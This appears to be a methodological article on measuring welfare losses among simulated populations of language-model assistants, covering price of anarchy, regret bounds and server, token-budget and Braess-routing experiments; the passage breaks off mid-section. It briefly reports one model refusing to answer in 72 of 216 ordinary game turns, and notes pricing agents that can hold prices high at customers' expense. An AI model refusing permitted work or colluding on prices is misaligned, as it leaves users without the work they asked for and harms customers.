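# Measuring welfare losses in simulated populations of language-model assistants

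## Why separate assistants can leave their users worse off

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for one user, such as booking appointments, comparing prices or submitting code. When many people have one, the assistants compete for things their users share, such as a clinic's calendar, a road or a queue for computing time. Researchers estimate how much worse off this competition leaves users by simulating these settings with many assistants and comparing the outcome with the best possible one, using measures from economics and game theory.

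Suppose a hundred people have assistants that all use one online service, and the service can answer only a limited number of requests a minute. An assistant that sends more requests, or retries sooner after a refusal, finishes its own user's job earlier but makes the other ninety-nine users wait longer. Since every assistant works only for its own user, they all send more requests. All hundred people then wait longer than they would have if the assistants had held back, even though no assistant has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone.

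Shared services already carry some of this load. In its availability report for May 2026, GitHub (2026), a code-hosting service, listed nine incidents of degraded service and attributed the rapid growth of its traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. The company had started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025. By February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. Automated requests can also put more load on a site's servers than human ones. Fastly, a content-delivery company, reports in *AI Traffic Growth* that over 51% of AI requests on its network went back to a site's own servers, compared with under 9% of human requests.

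None of this evidence measures how much welfare competing assistants destroy. Crawlers, which collect text in bulk to train models, made 85% of the AI bot requests that Fastly counted. Most of GitHub's incidents had other direct triggers, including a database migration and a wrongly suspended account.

### Externalities, welfare and equilibrium

Economists call the delay that one user's requests impose on others an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it. Drivers choosing their own routes do not generally minimise total travel time, because they do not bear the delays they impose on other drivers. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces this point back to Dupuit in 1849.

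To measure the damage, a study must calculate welfare, the total of what all users get from an outcome. It must also state the scale, such as money, minutes saved or the value of finished jobs. The optimum is the highest welfare that any joint plan could reach, and the share of optimum is welfare divided by the optimum.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the usual prediction for agents that each pursue their own goals, but it need not be good for the group. In a social dilemma, the choice that is best for each agent individually leaves them all worse off if they all make it. The lecture chapter *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* contains a version for any number of players. Each player receives 2 points for every other player who cooperates, plus 1 point for refusing to cooperate. Refusing earns a player one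 point more whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse. Ten players get 10 points in total if they all refuse and 180 if they all cooperate.

### The shared resource in numbers

An assistant on a shared service usually has more than two options, since it decides how much to take. Let there be n users, and let user i's assistant take an amount x_i, zero or more, of a resource of size 1. Write X for the total that all of them take. Every unit is worth 1 − X, so its value falls as the resource fills up, and user i receives

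x_i(1 − X).

For the online service, x_i is one assistant's request rate as a fraction of capacity, and 1 − X represents how well the service works under the load. Payoffs can be negative, because requests do their users more harm than good once demand exceeds capacity.

To find the equilibrium, let T be the amount that everyone else takes. User i then gets x_i(1 − T − x_i), which is highest where its derivative, 1 − T − 2x_i, equals zero. Since T + x_i = X, this means x_i = 1 − X. The right-hand side is the same for every user, so all take the same amount x. Substituting X = nx gives x = 1/(n+1). The total is therefore n/(n+1), each user gets 1/(n+1)², and welfare is n/(n+1)². This is the only equilibrium because an assistant would take nothing only if the others had used up the whole resource, and those others would then gain by cutting back.

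The payoffs sum to X(1 − X), which depends only on the total X and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at X = 1/2. The total payoff at equilibrium is therefore 4n/(n+1)² of this maximum.

| Users | Total taken in equilibrium | Equilibrium welfare | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 64% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.055 | 22% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 6% |

A promise to hold back does not last because each assistant can help its own user by breaking it. With four users and equal shares, each assistant takes 1/8 at the optimum and each user gets 0.0625. If three assistants keep to 1/8, the fourth does best for its user by taking 5/16. That user gains 0.035, and the other three users lose 0.070 in total. The loss grows with the number of users because each assistant counts only the damage to its own user's share, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

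Capping payoffs at zero when total demand exceeds capacity, as the lecture chapter does, lowers welfare in the worst equilibrium for four users from 64% of the optimum to zero. If four assistants each take a third of the capacity, any three of them exhaust the resource, so the fourth gets zero whatever it does and has no reason to change. The cap therefore makes this an additional equilibrium, in which total welfare is zero.

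### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. When outcomes are measured as costs, the ratio is inverted, so 1 always means no loss. In the shared-resource game with negative payoffs allowed, the price of anarchy for n users is (n+1)²/(4n), or about 1.6 for four users and 4.5 for sixteen.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, studied how much performance a network loses when its users act without a central authority. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but they used the worst equilibrium to measure the loss from having no coordination at all. They called this measure the "coordination ratio" when they first published the work at a conference in 1999, and Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001. Their simplest case has two identical links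 and two agents, each with one unit of traffic. If each agent picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its own choice. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busier link is therefore 1.5, whereas a planner could keep it to 1. They proved that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two identical links, however many agents use them.

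Much of the measure's popularity came from a result about traffic. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that if the delay on every road rises linearly with its traffic, drivers who each take their quickest route spend at most 4/3 of the minimum total time, however large the network. An example from the economist Pigou, worked through in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007), reaches this limit with only two roads. One road always takes an hour. The other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers on it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and everyone needs an hour. Sending half the drivers down each road would cut the average to the minimum of three quarters of an hour, and one hour is 4/3 of that.

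Extra capacity can even make matters worse. In Braess's paradox, drivers split evenly between two routes, and each trip takes 1.5 hours. When a connecting road that adds no travel time opens, it is in each driver's interest to use it, and every trip then takes 2 hours.

The figure of 4/3 does not apply to assistants in general. The theorem assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and that all the traffic must travel. Roughgarden and Tardos found no upper limit on the ratio when delays rise faster than linearly. In the shared-resource game, the assistants also decide how much to demand, and the loss approaches the entire optimum as users are added, even though the value of each unit falls linearly.

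The worst equilibrium may also be rare. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) contains a game whose worst equilibrium has twice the optimal cost. Agents that start from a random point and adjust reach the optimal equilibrium about 74% of the time, so the average cost is only 1.26 times the optimum.

### Why researchers simulate

Experiments are needed because formulas like these assume that agents reach an equilibrium, and language models often do not.

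Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had groups of agents submit jobs to two simulated servers, with each agent trying to finish its own job before a deadline. In one test, nine agents remained for the final round. One server could process six jobs and the other two, and all nine agents had just seen evidence that the larger server was working again after a failure. When the instructions also explained how a server could recover, every agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server in all 24 repetitions, so six jobs finished and the smaller server was unused. This was not an equilibrium, because any one agent could have raised its chance of success from six in nine to certainty by switching. If agents don't randomize their choices, the equilibria of that round put seven agents on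 the larger server and two on the smaller, and eight jobs finish, which is the optimum. The price of anarchy over those equilibria is therefore 1, meaning no loss, but the agents finished a quarter fewer jobs than the optimum.

Agents' choices can also depend on how information is presented. In another test by Ezaki and colleagues, twelve agents had to decide whether to try a server that had recovered but that a delayed status report still listed as down. The researchers presented the same capacities in either a compact layout or a longer one that dated each server's entry separately and labelled the figures as delayed. When the instructions explained recovery, 1.4% of Haiku agents tried the server with the compact layout and 99.3% with the longer one. The actions, capacities and payoffs were identical, so a game-theoretic model of the servers would give the same result for both. In one condition,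 adding the 69-word explanation of recovery cut missed deadlines for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 60.9% to 6.8%. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the explanation contained new information that a perfectly rational player might also have responded to.

Simulated agents can also underuse a shared resource, the opposite of the overuse that the shared-resource game predicts. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent, and had the agents share one overnight budget of tokens, the units of text in which providers meter the use of a model. The budget was too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another reached 30% of the optimum, while a coordinator, one agent serving all the users at once, reached 64%. In the larger teams, many of the separate agents never acted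 at all. Competition also cannot explain why the coordinator fell 36% short of the optimum, since it had no rivals. Such a study measures the realised loss, which is the gap between the optimum and what the agents achieved, whether or not they reached an equilibrium.

Departures from equilibrium sometimes improve average outcomes. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) placed simple learning programs in the Braess road network. Some populations repeatedly jumped from the equilibrium towards the optimum and slid back, and on average they did better than they would have at equilibrium. The settings that produced these cycles were not stable, because the designer of any one program could gain by choosing different settings for it.

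A live experiment would be more convincing than a simulated one, but it is hard to run. Suppose a company gives half of its users' assistants a rule that makes them send fewer requests. The other half get faster service because both halves share one queue. The comparison makes the rule look harmful to the users who have it, even if everyone would gain if all the assistants followed it. Testing each rule on a separate whole market would avoid this problem, but few companies control one whole market, let alone several comparable ones. In a simulation, the researcher can run the same population under each rule. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that experiments on AI agents are cheap to run at scale and can have stakes like those the agents would face in real use.

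### The case that assistants raise welfare

Many economists expect assistants to leave their users better off. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that the main promise of AI agents is to lower transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An assistant can collect many quotes at once and read every review. It can hold several negotiations in parallel and keep them going for months without using up its user's time. It can also steer its user away from a phone contract that doesn't suit the user's habits, which removes the profit that firms make from such mistakes. Some matching systems that work well in theory require people to rank long lists of options. Few people will do this by hand, but assistants could do it for them.

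The same economists expect assistants to create externalities. When tailoring a job application takes almost no effort, employers receive many more applications, screening becomes more expensive and good candidates are harder to pick out. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare "an empirical question". Hadfield and Koh argue that the mistakes assistants make when buying for their users need not distort prices in a large market, provided the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. That condition would fail if assistants shared a bias towards certain marketplaces.

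A loss to the assistants' users, even if measured correctly, may be a gain to someone else. The lecture chapter also covers firms that each choose how much of a product to sell, and in suitable units their profits follow exactly the formula x_i(1 − X). Sixteen competing firms earn 22% of what they could earn together as a cartel, but their customers pay a margin over cost of 1/17 instead of the cartel's 1/2. If the customers' welfare is counted too, the same choices by the firms give a total of about 0.498 under competition, compared with 0.375 under the cartel.

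## Choosing a welfare measure and dividing up the loss

A researcher must decide whose welfare to count, what unit to measure it in, how to add it up and what to compare the total with. These choices affect the size of the reported loss and sometimes which of two systems looks better, so the researcher should make them before running the simulation.

### Whose welfare, and in what unit

Suppose an assistant buys a lamp that its user values at $50 and that costs the seller $20 to supply. At a price of $30, the user gains $20 and the seller $10. At $45, the user gains $5 and the seller $25. The total gain is $30 at both prices, so a study that counts everyone finds no loss from the higher price, while one that counts only the assistants' users finds that they lose three quarters of their gain.

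The simplest remedy is to publish both answers, since neither is wrong. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports separate figures for consumer surplus (what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid), producer surplus (sellers' revenue minus their costs) and total welfare.

The unit matters as much. Ezaki and colleagues, whose agents submitted jobs to two simulated servers, ran a control in which neither server failed. Sixteen agents running on GPT-6 Luna had one job each. The larger server could finish six jobs a round and the smaller one two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all sixteen went to the larger server. The ten that it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. Three reasonable units give three different verdicts on this:

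- Jobs done: all sixteen jobs finished before the deadline, so there was no loss.
- Requests honoured: the agents sent 36 requests and the servers accepted 16 of them, or 44%.
- Delay: the average job waited 1.25 rounds. It waited 0.83 rounds when the researchers hid the request counts, and a planner who filled both servers every round could have cut the wait to 0.5.

Two units can also rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. In the tests where the larger server failed and recovered, with one version of the Luna agents' instructions and reports, 6.8% of jobs missed their deadlines and the average delay was 2.16 rounds, counting each unfinished job as four rounds. With another version, 15.1% missed their deadlines but the average delay was shorter, at 2.06 rounds. The first version is better for users who need their jobs by the deadline, and the second for users who mainly want them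 soon.

### Adding users together

Most studies add up the users' payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a two-player bargaining game and mentions an alternative, Nash social welfare, which multiplies the payoffs. The product falls sharply when any one user gets very little, so this measure favours more equal outcomes. But it only works when every payoff is above zero, which rules it out for many simulations. For example, if nine users each have one job and the servers can finish only eight, at least one user gets zero, so the product is zero whatever the agents do.

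Using each user's chance of success avoids the zeros. Suppose seven of the nine agents choose a server that can finish six jobs and two choose a server that can finish two. Seven users then have a 6/7 chance of success and two are certain to succeed. If six agents choose the first server and three choose the second, six users are certain to succeed and three have a 2/3 chance. Eight jobs finish in both cases, so the chances have the same sum, but their product is 0.34 for the first split and 0.30 for the second.

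Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. Some studies rescale each user's payoff to run from 0 to 1. They should state that this makes a user with $5 at stake count as much as one with $500.

### Yardsticks and scales

A total means little without something to compare it with. Besides the optimum and an equilibrium, a study can use a coordinator or random choice, which shows what agents would achieve without thinking at all. The worst possible outcome is useful mainly for setting the bottom of a scale, as in normalised efficiency:

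normalised efficiency = (realised welfare − worst welfare) / (optimum − worst welfare).

A public goods game shows how much the scale matters. Each player starts with 1 point and either keeps it or puts it in a pot. The pot doubles, and all the players share it equally. Each player ends with 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does. With more than two players this is a social dilemma, because a player gets back less than 1 point from its own contribution. Every contribution adds one point to the group's total, so universal defection is the worst possible outcome. Its normalised efficiency is therefore 0%, even though it achieves 50% of the optimum.

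The share of optimum also changes when a constant is added to every payoff, even though this changes nothing important. If the researcher gives every player 8 extra points regardless of what they do, each player gets 9 out of a possible 10 points under universal defection, or 90% of the optimum, while normalised efficiency is still 0%.

The same objection applies to the price of anarchy, as *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues. One of its games has two agents and two equilibria. Each agent pays 1 in the good equilibrium and w in the bad one, where w can be any number above 1. If w is 10, the price of anarchy is 10. Charging each agent a fixed fee of 90 lowers it to 100/91, or about 1.1, although neither agent has any reason to behave differently.

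Normalised efficiency has its own weakness, because it depends on a worst case that may never happen. If nine agents facing the two servers are allowed to wait, the worst case is that they all wait and no jobs finish. Finishing six jobs out of a possible eight then scores 75%. If every agent must pick a server, the worst case is that all nine pick the smaller one and two jobs finish, which lowers the score for the same six jobs to 67%. A study should therefore report the raw totals for the optimum, the worst case and the agents, so that readers can calculate efficiency on either scale.

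### The server experiment

The main test by Ezaki and colleagues is small enough to calculate every yardstick exactly. Sixteen agents had one job each and four rounds to finish it. The researchers' code made the choices in the first three rounds, in which seven jobs finished, and left nine agents to choose freely in the last. In that round, if m agents choose the larger server and b choose the smaller one, the number of jobs that finish is

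min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The nine agents received identical prompts, including a success record that showed the larger server working again. They chose simultaneously, could not communicate, and were not told that only nine remained.

The researchers tested five models, with 24 groups of nine agents for each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent all or nearly all of their requests to the larger server and finished between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs on average. Sol and Opus used medium reasoning effort, so some deliberation did not prevent the crowding. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite error, sending 147 of its 216 requests to the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

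| Yardstick for the last round | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| Optimum, for example seven agents on the larger server and two on the smaller | 8 |
| Best result if all agents choose independently with the same probability (74% for the larger server) | 7.40 |
| Equilibrium in which all agents use the same probability (81%) | 7.29 |
| Each agent tosses a coin between the servers | 6.37 |
| All nine agents choose the larger server | 6 |
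| Each agent picks at random among the two servers and waiting | 4.82 |
| All nine agents wait | 0 |

The seven-to-two split is an equilibrium as well as an optimum. An agent on the larger server succeeds with probability 6/7, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to the smaller one. An agent on the smaller server is certain to succeed.

In the equilibrium at 81%, agents randomise between the two servers. They are willing to do this only if both servers offer the same chance of success, which happens when each agent picks the larger server with probability 0.811. Every request then has a 0.81 chance of success. The number of agents on the larger server, m, follows a binomial distribution, and averaging min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2) over that distribution gives 7.29 jobs.

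All five models did worse than agents that picked a server by coin toss would have done, but better than agents choosing at random from all three options. A report that a population "beat random choice" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the options the random agents chose from.

The percentage loss also depends on the period that a study covers. The two lost jobs are 25% of the eight that could have finished in the last round. Over the whole experiment, thirteen of a possible fifteen jobs finished, so the same loss is 13% of the optimum.

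### Dividing the two lost jobs

Comparing the yardsticks splits the loss of two jobs into three parts.

The first 0.60 of a job lost, from 8 down to 7.40, comes from a failure to coordinate. Agents with identical prompts have the same probability of choosing each server, so the number that arrives at each one varies by chance. This would happen even if every agent wanted to maximise the group's total. The data fit this account. Ezaki and colleagues estimated the probabilities from eleven groups and predicted the result of a twelfth as if its agents chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average prediction differed from the observed average by only 0.056 jobs.

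The next 0.11, from 7.40 to 7.29, is the equilibrium loss. When agents choose the larger server 74% of the time, a request there succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 71% on the smaller server. An agent working only for its own user therefore prefers the larger server, and agents choose it more often until the two success rates are equal.

The remaining 1.29 comes from agents that did not choose well for their own users, since an agent that switched servers alone would have raised its chance of success from 2/3 to 1. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the agent knew, and these agents did not know that nine of them were left. The researchers therefore ran a version that included the number. Haiku still chose the larger server every time, so the missing number does not explain its behaviour. For Luna, including the number increased crowding with one layout of the status report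 and reduced it with the other.

This division uses the equilibrium in which all agents choose with the same probabilities. If we use the seven-to-two equilibrium instead, the equilibrium loss is zero and the other two parts make up the whole loss. The first comparison is more useful here because the agents had identical prompts, which could not have assigned seven of them to one option and two to the other.

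The choice of equilibrium matters even more when some equilibria are much worse than others. In the game where each agent pays either 1 or 10, two agents stuck at 10 are making no mistakes. A researcher would classify their loss as an equilibrium loss when measuring against the bad equilibrium, but as a failure to coordinate when measuring against the good one. *DICE* (2026), which studies coordination among language-model agents, proves that such a loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when the agents are in equilibrium in every round.

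Two models can have similar total losses for different reasons. In one version of the server test, each agent also received a private random number with no instructions for using it. Opus refused to answer in 72 of 216 cases, which the simulator treated as waiting. Its groups finished 5.71 jobs, or 2.29 below the optimum, while Haiku's groups were 2.00 below. But Opus groups sent only six requests on average, which can finish at most six jobs. At least 2.0 of their 2.29 lost jobs were therefore due to missing requests, whereas none of Haiku's loss was. Waiting in the last round can never help a user, so it is a mistake whatever the other agents do.

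Whether crowding causes any loss also depends on the environment. With n jobs left, h rounds to go and server capacities a and b, the most jobs that can finish is the smaller of n and h(a + b). When Ezaki and colleagues gave the nine agents a second round, Haiku and Luna again sent every request to the larger server. Six jobs finished in the first round and three in the second, for a total of nine, the most possible.

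### Giving agents distinct numbers

If identical prompts cause the crowding, giving each agent something different, such as a number, should reduce it. But simply having a number in the prompt might also help, so the researchers gave agents either no number, the same number as everyone else in their group, or a different number from the rest of their group. The last two conditions used the same 24 numbers and the same set of prompts, and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

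| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Distinct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose the larger server almost equally often with a common number (160 of 216 requests) and with distinct numbers (158), but the choices were distributed differently within each group. In an earlier test with Sol, no agent with a number below 0.7 chose the smaller server, but 44 of the 66 agents with higher numbers did. A group that shares a high number therefore tends to move to the smaller server together. Seven of the 24 groups with a common number sent most of their requests to the smaller server and finished only two to four jobs. The other seventeen sent every request to the larger server, as they would have without a number.

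The two conditions contained the same prompts and nearly the same proportion of each choice, so scoring agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference. The measure therefore has to be the group's total. The effect also depends on the model, since distinct numbers made no difference for Haiku and no significant difference for Luna.

A rule that relies on independent random numbers leaves some loss even if every agent obeys it. In another test, agents with a random number below 0.22 had to use the smaller server and the rest the larger one. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly but finished only 7.46 jobs, because the number of agents assigned to each server varied from group to group.

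### Bounds for agents that are not in equilibrium

Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) shows that many bounds on the price of anarchy also apply to agents that are not in equilibrium, because the proofs barely use the equilibrium assumption.

Let s be what the agents actually do and s* an optimal plan. For each agent i, calculate the payoff it would get by switching to its part of the plan while everyone else carries on as before, written u_i(s*_i, s_−i). A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the sum of these payoffs is always at least

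λW(s*) − μW(s),

where W is welfare. In a smooth game, one agent can do reasonably well by following the plan even if nobody else does, unless welfare is already high.

If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching. Welfare W(s) is then at least the sum of the switching payoffs, and so at least λW(s*) − μW(s). Rearranging gives

W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × W(s*).

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to rule out gains from switching. If agents could have gained by switching, the same proof works with that gain subtracted.

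The usual measure of the gain is regret. Over T rounds, agent i's regret r_i(T) is the extra payoff it would have received from the best single choice, repeated in every round, with the other agents' choices unchanged. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, wrote out the resulting inequality:

average welfare ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × optimum − 1/(1 + μ) × (total regret of all agents)/T.

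The derivation starts from the definition of regret. Each agent's actual payoff over the T rounds is at least what it would have earned by following its part of the optimal plan throughout, minus its regret. Summing this inequality over all agents and applying the smoothness condition in each round gives the result.

The last round of the server experiment fits one of Roughgarden's examples, a class called valid utility games. Extra requests to a server add less and less to the total, no agent gets less than its own request adds, and the agents' payoffs sum to the number of finished jobs. These games have λ = μ = 1, so every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimum, which is four jobs here. When all nine agents choose the larger server, each has a regret of 1/3 and the total regret is 3. The inequality then guarantees 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 jobs. Six finished, so the guarantee holds but is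 too loose to explain the result.

Total regret also differs from lost welfare. In this example, total regret is three jobs and lost welfare is two. Each agent's regret is what it would gain if it alone switched to the smaller server, but if all nine switched, only two jobs would finish.

*Learning in Games* (2016) gives the guarantees for several other settings. They hold for equilibria and, in the long run, for agents whose average regret shrinks to zero:

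| Setting | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Traffic with many tiny drivers and linear delays | Total cost at most 1.33 times the optimum |
| Shared resources with linear costs, where each agent adds noticeably to the load | Total cost at most 2.5 times the optimum |
| First-price auctions | Welfare at least 63% of the optimum |
| Auctions in which losing bidders also pay | Welfare at least 50% of the optimum |

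Whether these bounds apply depends on whose welfare the study counts. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that smoothness arguments do not work if the agents' own costs sum to less than the total social cost in even one outcome. This can easily happen in a study that counts harm to people who have no agent in the simulation.

Low regret is also a weaker sign of good play than it sounds. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that agents with vanishing regret approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Many patterns besides Nash equilibria meet this condition. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs learning agents whose regret vanishes at the fastest possible rate even though, in every round, each agent makes a choice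 that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that two sellers can keep their prices above any chosen level and still be in a coarse correlated equilibrium. High prices benefit the sellers and harm their customers, so low regret among the agents does not show how people on the other side of the market fare.

Another approach is to calculate how much the total can change when agents are only nearly in equilibrium. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) let each driver take a route up to a fraction ε slower than the fastest. If delays are polynomials of degree d, the total travel time can differ from its equilibrium value by a fraction of about √(dε) in either direction for small ε. With linear delays, drivers who tolerate a 1% slower route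 could change the total by about 10%.

One of their examples joins ten copies of Pigou's two-road network end to end. In equilibrium, everyone takes the congestible road at every stage, and the trip takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the fixed one-hour road exactly once, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, every trip takes 9.1 hours. The fastest available route then takes 9 hours, so each driver's trip is about 1% longer than it could be, but 9% shorter than in equilibrium.

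Small departures from perfect play can therefore have large effects, good or bad. But in networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, the total can rise by at most ε. Neither result covers the server experiment, because it has nine agents, each with a noticeable effect on the others, and the agents that crowded onto one server were far from equilibrium. Switching would have raised their chance of success by half.

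### Calculating regret from logs

To calculate regret, a researcher needs a record of every agent's choice in every round and a way to recompute payoffs. *How language model agents reshape price competition* calculates a seller's regret by keeping the rival's recorded prices fixed, working out what the seller would have earned by charging each possible price throughout, and subtracting the seller's actual profit from the highest of these profits.

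The same method works for the servers. Suppose one of nine assistants chooses the larger server four rounds in a row, with a new job each time:

| Round | Other agents on the larger server | Chance on the larger server | Chance on the smaller server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.40 |

The assistant can expect to finish 3.0 jobs. It could have expected 3.4 by always choosing the smaller server, so its regret is 0.4 jobs, or 0.1 per round. The regret is calculated from chances of success, not actual successes, so luck in the server's lottery doesn't affect it.

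Picking the better server in each round would have given 4.0 jobs, but regret compares the agent only with sticking to one server for the whole period. An agent can therefore have low regret and still miss obvious opportunities.

The calculation also assumes that the other agents would have done the same things regardless. This assumption is safe within a single simultaneous round but often fails over many rounds, because a rival may answer a price cut with its own. The pricing study therefore describes its figure as a diagnostic that depends on the recorded path, not as a measure of how well a seller would have done against a rival that responds. Where agents negotiate in free text, the researcher usually cannot recompute payoffs from the log and has to rerun the simulation with one agent's behaviour changed.

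### Why a realised loss is not a price of anarchy

Dividing the optimum by the realised total gives 8/6, or 1.33, for the agents that all chose the larger server. This equals the 4/3 limit for traffic with linear delays only by coincidence. The price of anarchy of the last round is 1 if agents do not randomise. If they do, it is at least 8/7.29, or 1.10, and at most 2 by Roughgarden's bound.

The price of anarchy is a property of the game, while the realised ratio also depends on the models and their prompts. Sol's ratio was 1.33 without numbers, 1.56 with a common number and 1.10 with distinct ones, although the servers, jobs and payoffs stayed the same. A low realised ratio doesn't guarantee a low price of anarchy, because the simulation may not have reached the worst equilibrium.

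A reader who mistakes 1.33 for a price of anarchy will conclude that self-interest wasted a quarter of the capacity, and may choose the wrong remedy, such as prices or penalties. In the division above, self-interest accounts for only 0.11 of the two lost jobs. Agents that cared about the whole group but received identical prompts could still have crowded onto the same server.

*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) defines a "generalized price of anarchy" for populations with any proportion of language-model agents, but still calculates the ratio from equilibria. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has a better name for what simulations measure, the "inefficiency ratio", which compares the total cost of any behaviour with the optimum, whether or not the behaviour is an equilibrium.

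An inefficiency ratio should be reported with the model version, the exact prompts and the date of the run. Ezaki and colleagues collected responses from Luna on four occasions in October 2026, using identical prompts that omitted the success record. The share of requests that went to the larger server ranged from 27% to 52% across the four occasions.

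## Building the environment and deciding what agents see

In a simulated environment, rules turn agents' choices into outcomes, and text describes the situation to the agents. The rules determine the optimum, but the text can change the realised welfare loss as much as the rules do. Timing, memory and layout therefore need as much care as the payoffs.

### Games, markets and workplaces

An abstract game reduces the shared resource to a few options and a payoff formula, as in the two-server experiment. The researcher can calculate the optimum and the equilibria exactly, and runs take little compute. For example, 18 agents choosing a route in each of 40 rounds make only 720 short decisions. But the game leaves out most of an assistant's work, such as reading files, asking questions and negotiating.

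Simulated markets include more of this work. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates one in which customers' assistants search for restaurants, question the restaurants' own agents, and pay. The researchers invented the customers and the menus, so they could still calculate the optimum, which is the total welfare when every customer buys from the cheapest restaurant that meets all their requirements. No order takes anything away from another customer, so the researchers could calculate this one customer at a time, and losses come from poor searches and poor choices rather than from crowding.

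Paliskara and colleagues built four tool-using workplaces, in which agents run commands, edit shared records and write to one another. In the one with a shared token budget, they assigned every job a value and found the exact optimum by comparing all the combinations of jobs that fitted the budget. The agents never saw these values and had to infer them from the deadlines and consequences that users described. The measured loss therefore depends partly on how well the researchers' values match those descriptions. In the clinic and group-booking environments, the researchers counted successes instead of calculating a best total.

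Realism also takes a lot of compute. One pass through 74 of these scenarios, with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents in each, requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario.

Calendar scheduling is a useful compromise. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private calendar and has the agents arrange meetings by message. A solver finds the least disruptive schedule, so the researchers can measure avoidable disruption even when the agents book every meeting.

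### Braess's paradox with 18 drivers

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses an abstract game to test how the description of past rounds affects play. The game is an example of Braess's paradox and comes from an experiment with human participants in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009).

Eighteen drivers travel from O to D, either through L or through R. A driver on O–L or R–D loses 10 points for every driver on that road, while a driver on L–D or O–R always loses 210. If nine drivers take each route, everyone loses 90 + 210 = 300 points. A driver who switched would lose 310, so this split is an equilibrium, and it is also the optimum.

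The second version of the game adds a zero-point bridge from L to R. Drivers can now take O–L, the bridge and R–D, avoiding both 210-point roads. The first driver to switch from the even split has a total of only 90 + 100 = 190 points. The new route stays attractive however many drivers use it, because a congestible road adds only 180 points even with all 18 drivers on it. Everyone therefore takes the bridge, and each driver's total is 180 + 180 = 360 points.

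A planner could have lowered the average cost to 298, slightly less than without the bridge, by sending two drivers over it and eight along each of the other routes. The price of anarchy is therefore 360/298, or 1.21, with the bridge and 1 without it. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* cites observations of the paradox on real roads in New York, Boston and Seoul.

Rapoport and colleagues found that paid human participants also moved towards the equilibrium routes as they gained experience, even though their earnings dropped sharply. On average, 14.8 of the 18 participants took the bridge.

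### Eight descriptions of the same history

Goodyear and colleagues replaced the people with 18 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played each version of the game for 40 rounds. Before every choice, an agent read a history of the earlier rounds. The researchers varied this history in three ways:

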